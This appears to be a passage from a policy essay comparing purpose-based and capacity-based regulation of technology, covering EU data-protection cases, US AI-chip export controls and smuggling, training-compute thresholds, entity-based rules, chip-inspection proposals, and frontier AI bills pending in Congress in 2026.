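Research and statistics normally count as compatible with any original purpose. That rule is generous, given what Seltzer and Anderson found about statistical offices in wartime.

The EU's highest court applied the test in 2022, in a case about Digi, a Hungarian telecoms company. After a technical fault, Digi had copied customers' records into a test database. It left them there for well over a year, until a hacker got in and told the company. The judges thought that fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose of serving those customers, but that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the testing required. The time limit mattered at least as much as the purpose, because anyone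 who finds a forgotten copy can use it.

In November 2021 a man died after leaving a restaurant in Mainz, Germany, and the police looked for witnesses. Guests had checked in with Luca, a phone app for tracing covid infections. Police obtained the contact details of 21 people through the local health office, although German law barred this use. The press found out, and the prosecutors apologised. The rule did not stop the police, but everyone could see that they had broken it, whereas without a declared purpose this would have been an ordinary police inquiry.

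Eurodac shows the limits of purpose limitation. The EU set up this fingerprint database in 2003 to work out which country should handle an asylum claim. Since 2015, an EU regulation has let police search it for suspects in serious crimes. The principle binds the people who hold the data, but it only slows down a legislature. Congress, for example, lifted the confidentiality of the American census in 1942. Koops would probably not call Eurodac function creep, since the EU changed the purpose in public and after debate.

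The AI Act handles one especially risky kind of data better. Checking a system for bias may require data on people's race or health, which the GDPR otherwise protects strictly. The Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, and the Digital Omnibus widened the permission, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under the original provision, providers had to use technical means to restrict reuse, keep the data from other companies, and delete the data once they had corrected the bias. They therefore had to limit what the data could be used for, in addition to promising how they would use it.

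### Exported AI chips

American export controls on AI chips combine the two kinds of rule. A chip's capacity decides whether it needs a licence. To score a chip, the Commerce Department multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores

989 × 16 = 15,824

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Exporters also have to find out who will use the chips and for what, and they may not ship chips that they know, or have reason to know, are for the Chinese military. Buyers usually sign a statement of how the chips will be used.

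A precise capacity limit lets designers build products that fall just below it, and Nvidia did this quickly. The first version of the capacity test, in October 2022, covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with one another. Nvidia slowed the data links on two chips and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. The government dropped the link criterion a year later, but by then the Chinese company DeepSeek had H800s, and it used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model.

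In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its rules on selling chips to China. It had normally refused licences for chips such as the H200, which matches the H100 in speed but has more memory. It now agreed to consider licences case by case for chips that scored less than 21,000, subject to conditions on memory speed, independent testing in the United States and the volume of sales. Exporters also had to show that buyers would screen their own customers. Some Chinese buyers could now get these chips if they gave the right assurances.

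Buyers can give false assurances about who will use a technology. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, and gave a middle estimate of about 140,000. Typically, a company in a third country, often a new one, orders servers and declares itself the end user, then sends them on to China. American prosecutors have alleged that one group kept dummy servers to show to auditors.

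*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 about chips that had allegedly reached China through an Nvidia customer. Huang said he had not known about any diversion. A senator asked whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips sold to that customer, as he had told a reporter earlier that year.

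The declarations still have some value, because a prosecutor can convict a smuggler by proving that the buyer lied about where the chips were going, without showing what anyone in China did with them. But this helps only after somebody has noticed that the chips are missing.

Counting could be easier if chips reported their location, as the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. A server in Singapore could rule out China this way, since the nearest Chinese province is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. But the check can't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent time on a chip in Malaysia without moving any hardware,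 and export law has traditionally dealt with moving goods.

### Counting operations

General-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have no single intended purpose, so the AI Act treats them differently. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also change the threshold, or designate models below it as posing a systemic risk.

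AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California, New York and Illinois, which have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that legislators raised from $100 million while considering the bill.

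Training adds about four operations per parameter to the two that a model needs to process each token, because it also means working backwards through the model to adjust it. The total for reading through the training text is therefore

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

The table applies this to developers' published figures.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Over the EU's line? | Over California's? |
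|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Lennart Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute is the best first filter. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and developers can estimate the total before they start, whereas they can test a model's abilities only once it exists. Compute also tracks cost, so small companies and most academics fall below the threshold, and outsiders can check the reported total against chips and electricity bills. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, crossing the threshold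 should trigger a closer look, and the results should determine what the developer has to do.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing and risk is too weak and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. Within a year, much smaller models outperformed Falcon 180B, including Llama 3 8B, which had used about a fifth of the computing. Developers can also improve a finished model with little extra computing, for example by giving it tools or teaching it to work in steps. She recommended that governments at least use thresholds that change with the field, combine them with other measures, and state which risks they are meant to address.

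DeepSeek-V3 strengthened Hooker's case a few months later. On most of the tests DeepSeek published, it roughly matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B, with less than a tenth of the training operations, and it stayed below the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to produce R1, which reasons at length before it answers and is much better at mathematics and programming. The further training cost about $294,000, or about 5% of the cost DeepSeek had reported for V3.

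Since then, the leading companies have spent heavily on this stage too. xAI used roughly as much computing to train Grok 4 on tasks with rewards as it had used on text. If a law counts all of this, the total is still a reasonable guide to which developers are at the frontier. But it is a worse guide to what a particular model can do, because that increasingly depends on how long the user lets the model run before it answers, which no training threshold counts.

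A fixed computing threshold also becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. With H100s at $2 an hour and 25% of top speed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $22 million. If a dollar bought 30% more computing each year, the cost would fall to about $6 million after five years, and the threshold would cover many companies that nobody had worried about. The one-gigawatt site described earlier would cross it in about 12 hours. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by mid-2025, when it was only a year old. Meanwhile, better methods let developers build dangerous models below the threshold.

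### Regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by the policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes a way around the counting problem. The law would apply to companies, for instance those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, as financial regulation applies to banks. Accountants already measure spending. A company could not escape the rules by training ten models just below a threshold, and its duties would also cover models that it uses only internally.

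A spending rule can miss a small company that matters. DeepSeek said that the final run for V3 cost $5.6 million, although its total spending was certainly much higher. The rule can also catch a large firm whose AI mostly chooses adverts. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that some error is tolerable if the duties are modest and mostly about openness. That is reasonable for reporting duties, but less so for a power to block releases.

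A rule can also depend on the number of users. One provision of a draft statute by Ball applies when a company and its affiliates together average 25 million American users a month. Unlike nearly every other rule here, it measures actual use, but nobody can know the number until the product is already popular.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Governments could also monitor data centres. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the location of any computing cluster that could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That threshold equals about 101,000 H100s, so a one-gigawatt site would exceed it ninefold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2024 would have created an office to oversee advanced models, chips and the companies that rent out chips,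 but it did not pass.

A cluster's reported size does not show how the cluster is used. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model it was training. The company would declare its training runs and keep records of them. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and recompute parts of the declared runs to see whether the fingerprints matched.

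The sampling is surprisingly cheap. Suppose that a company secretly puts 1% of its chips on a banned run. If inspectors examine 300 chips, the chance that they miss all of the guilty ones is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so they have about a 95% chance of catching the company, whether it has 50,000 chips or 500,000. Doing it would be much harder. Somebody has to build logging that the owner can't tamper with, and inspectors need a complete list of chips, which smuggling makes doubtful. Nuclear inspectors had the same difficulty with the programme that Iraq had not declared. Companies would also resist letting inspectors near their models. No country has adopted a system like this for AI.

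### Which kind of rule is better?

The main argument for purpose rules is that most uses of a general technology are harmless. If the EU regulated every language model as it plans to regulate hiring tools, a baker who used one to write a menu would pay for safeguards meant to protect job applicants. Purpose rules also put duties on someone who knows the setting, such as a hospital, which understands its patients better than a chip maker does.

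Rules that depend on a declared purpose work worst where people can easily switch to another use without outsiders seeing it, as at a large AI data centre. They also give people a reason to describe their activities misleadingly, as India did when it called its 1974 nuclear bomb test a peaceful explosion.

Capacity rules are harder to evade than rules based on declared purpose, because a company can quickly redescribe its purpose but can't easily conceal a gigawatt of electricity demand. They also still apply when control passes to someone with different plans. However, they burden harmless users, such as a laboratory that needs a restricted chip to study proteins. Companies can still evade them, as Nvidia showed with the H800, but Nvidia had to change its product to do so, while a buyer can evade a purpose rule by lying on a form.

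Whether declared purpose or capability is the better basis for a rule probably depends on when the harm becomes visible. Someone rejected by a hiring system knows it, can complain, and may win compensation. A regulator can wait for that complaint, so a purpose rule makes sense. Waiting for complaints would be too late with a biological weapon, and people who intercept phone calls don't tell the callers. For harms like these, duties based on what the equipment or model can do are safer.

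The exchanges closed the bucket shops by gaining control of the price quotations, not the wires. Similarly, a government worried about one use of a technology can sometimes restrict an ingredient that only this use needs, such as synthetic DNA for a biological weapon, without restricting the computers.

### When a declaration is worth having

A declaration is most useful when somebody can easily check it. British fuel suppliers dye lightly taxed diesel red, so an inspector can check for it by taking a sample from a car's tank. Inspectors can count the fuel rods at a reactor about as easily. By contrast, regulators can't verify from outside an AI company's claim that it trains models only for science, so they should give that claim little more weight than an advertisement.

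A rule that depends on a declared purpose also works only if breaking the declaration costs more than it brings in. Suppose a firm with €1 billion in worldwide turnover could save €3 million by describing a hiring tool as something else. The maximum fine under the AI Act for breaking the high-risk duties is 3% of turnover, or €30 million for this firm. Lying pays unless the firm thinks it has at least a 10% chance of receiving that fine, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. Signing a false statement to the US government about exported chips can lead to prison, but that threat deters an employee more than a company abroad that expects to close before anyone inspects it.

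Even a declaration that nobody can enforce may help if it makes a later change of use visible, as in the Mainz case. This works only when the purpose is specific. Journalists could compare "tracing covid infections" with what the police did, which would have been impossible with "improving our services", a phrase common in privacy notices. Public declarations are better than confidential ones because outsiders can make this comparison, and regulators should require companies to restate theirs after a sale or a new lease.

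Some declarations may do harm. An exporter that thinks a buyer's signature fulfills its duty may look less closely at a new company with no website that is ordering $50 million of servers.

### The American bills of late 2026

In December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were pending in the US Congress. They mostly use capacity to decide which companies are covered, then require those companies to make statements that others can check.

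Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the earliest bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal backing, and the details below come from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the stage that made R1 so much better than V3. Its higher tiers use Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating companies.

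| Developer | What puts it in the tier | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each model, and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with an annual audit |
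| Very large frontier | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Have a licensed outside body assess it, with reports at least every six months |

The published report must include the model's "intended utilization", and a developer who knowingly misstates it risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. But declaring a modest purpose would not reduce any of the duties in the table. This avoids the main temptation in the EU's approach, where developers can reduce their work by declaring a narrower purpose. However, the bill covers only models designed for generality, so a developer might avoid it by saying that a very large biology model was never meant to be general.

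The July bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds, but not lower them, to account for progress in algorithms and hardware. Raising them makes sense when cheaper computing brings firms that pose little danger under the rules, but more efficient training is a reason to lower them.

The July version left much purpose-based regulation to the states. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, but still let them regulate how people and companies use AI. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

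Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so their intentions for the model would not be a defence.

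SAFE would also let the government require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or to limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include computing power. Most of the capacity-based rules described here use size to trigger paperwork and tests, but this one could restrict size itself. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of SAFE's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.
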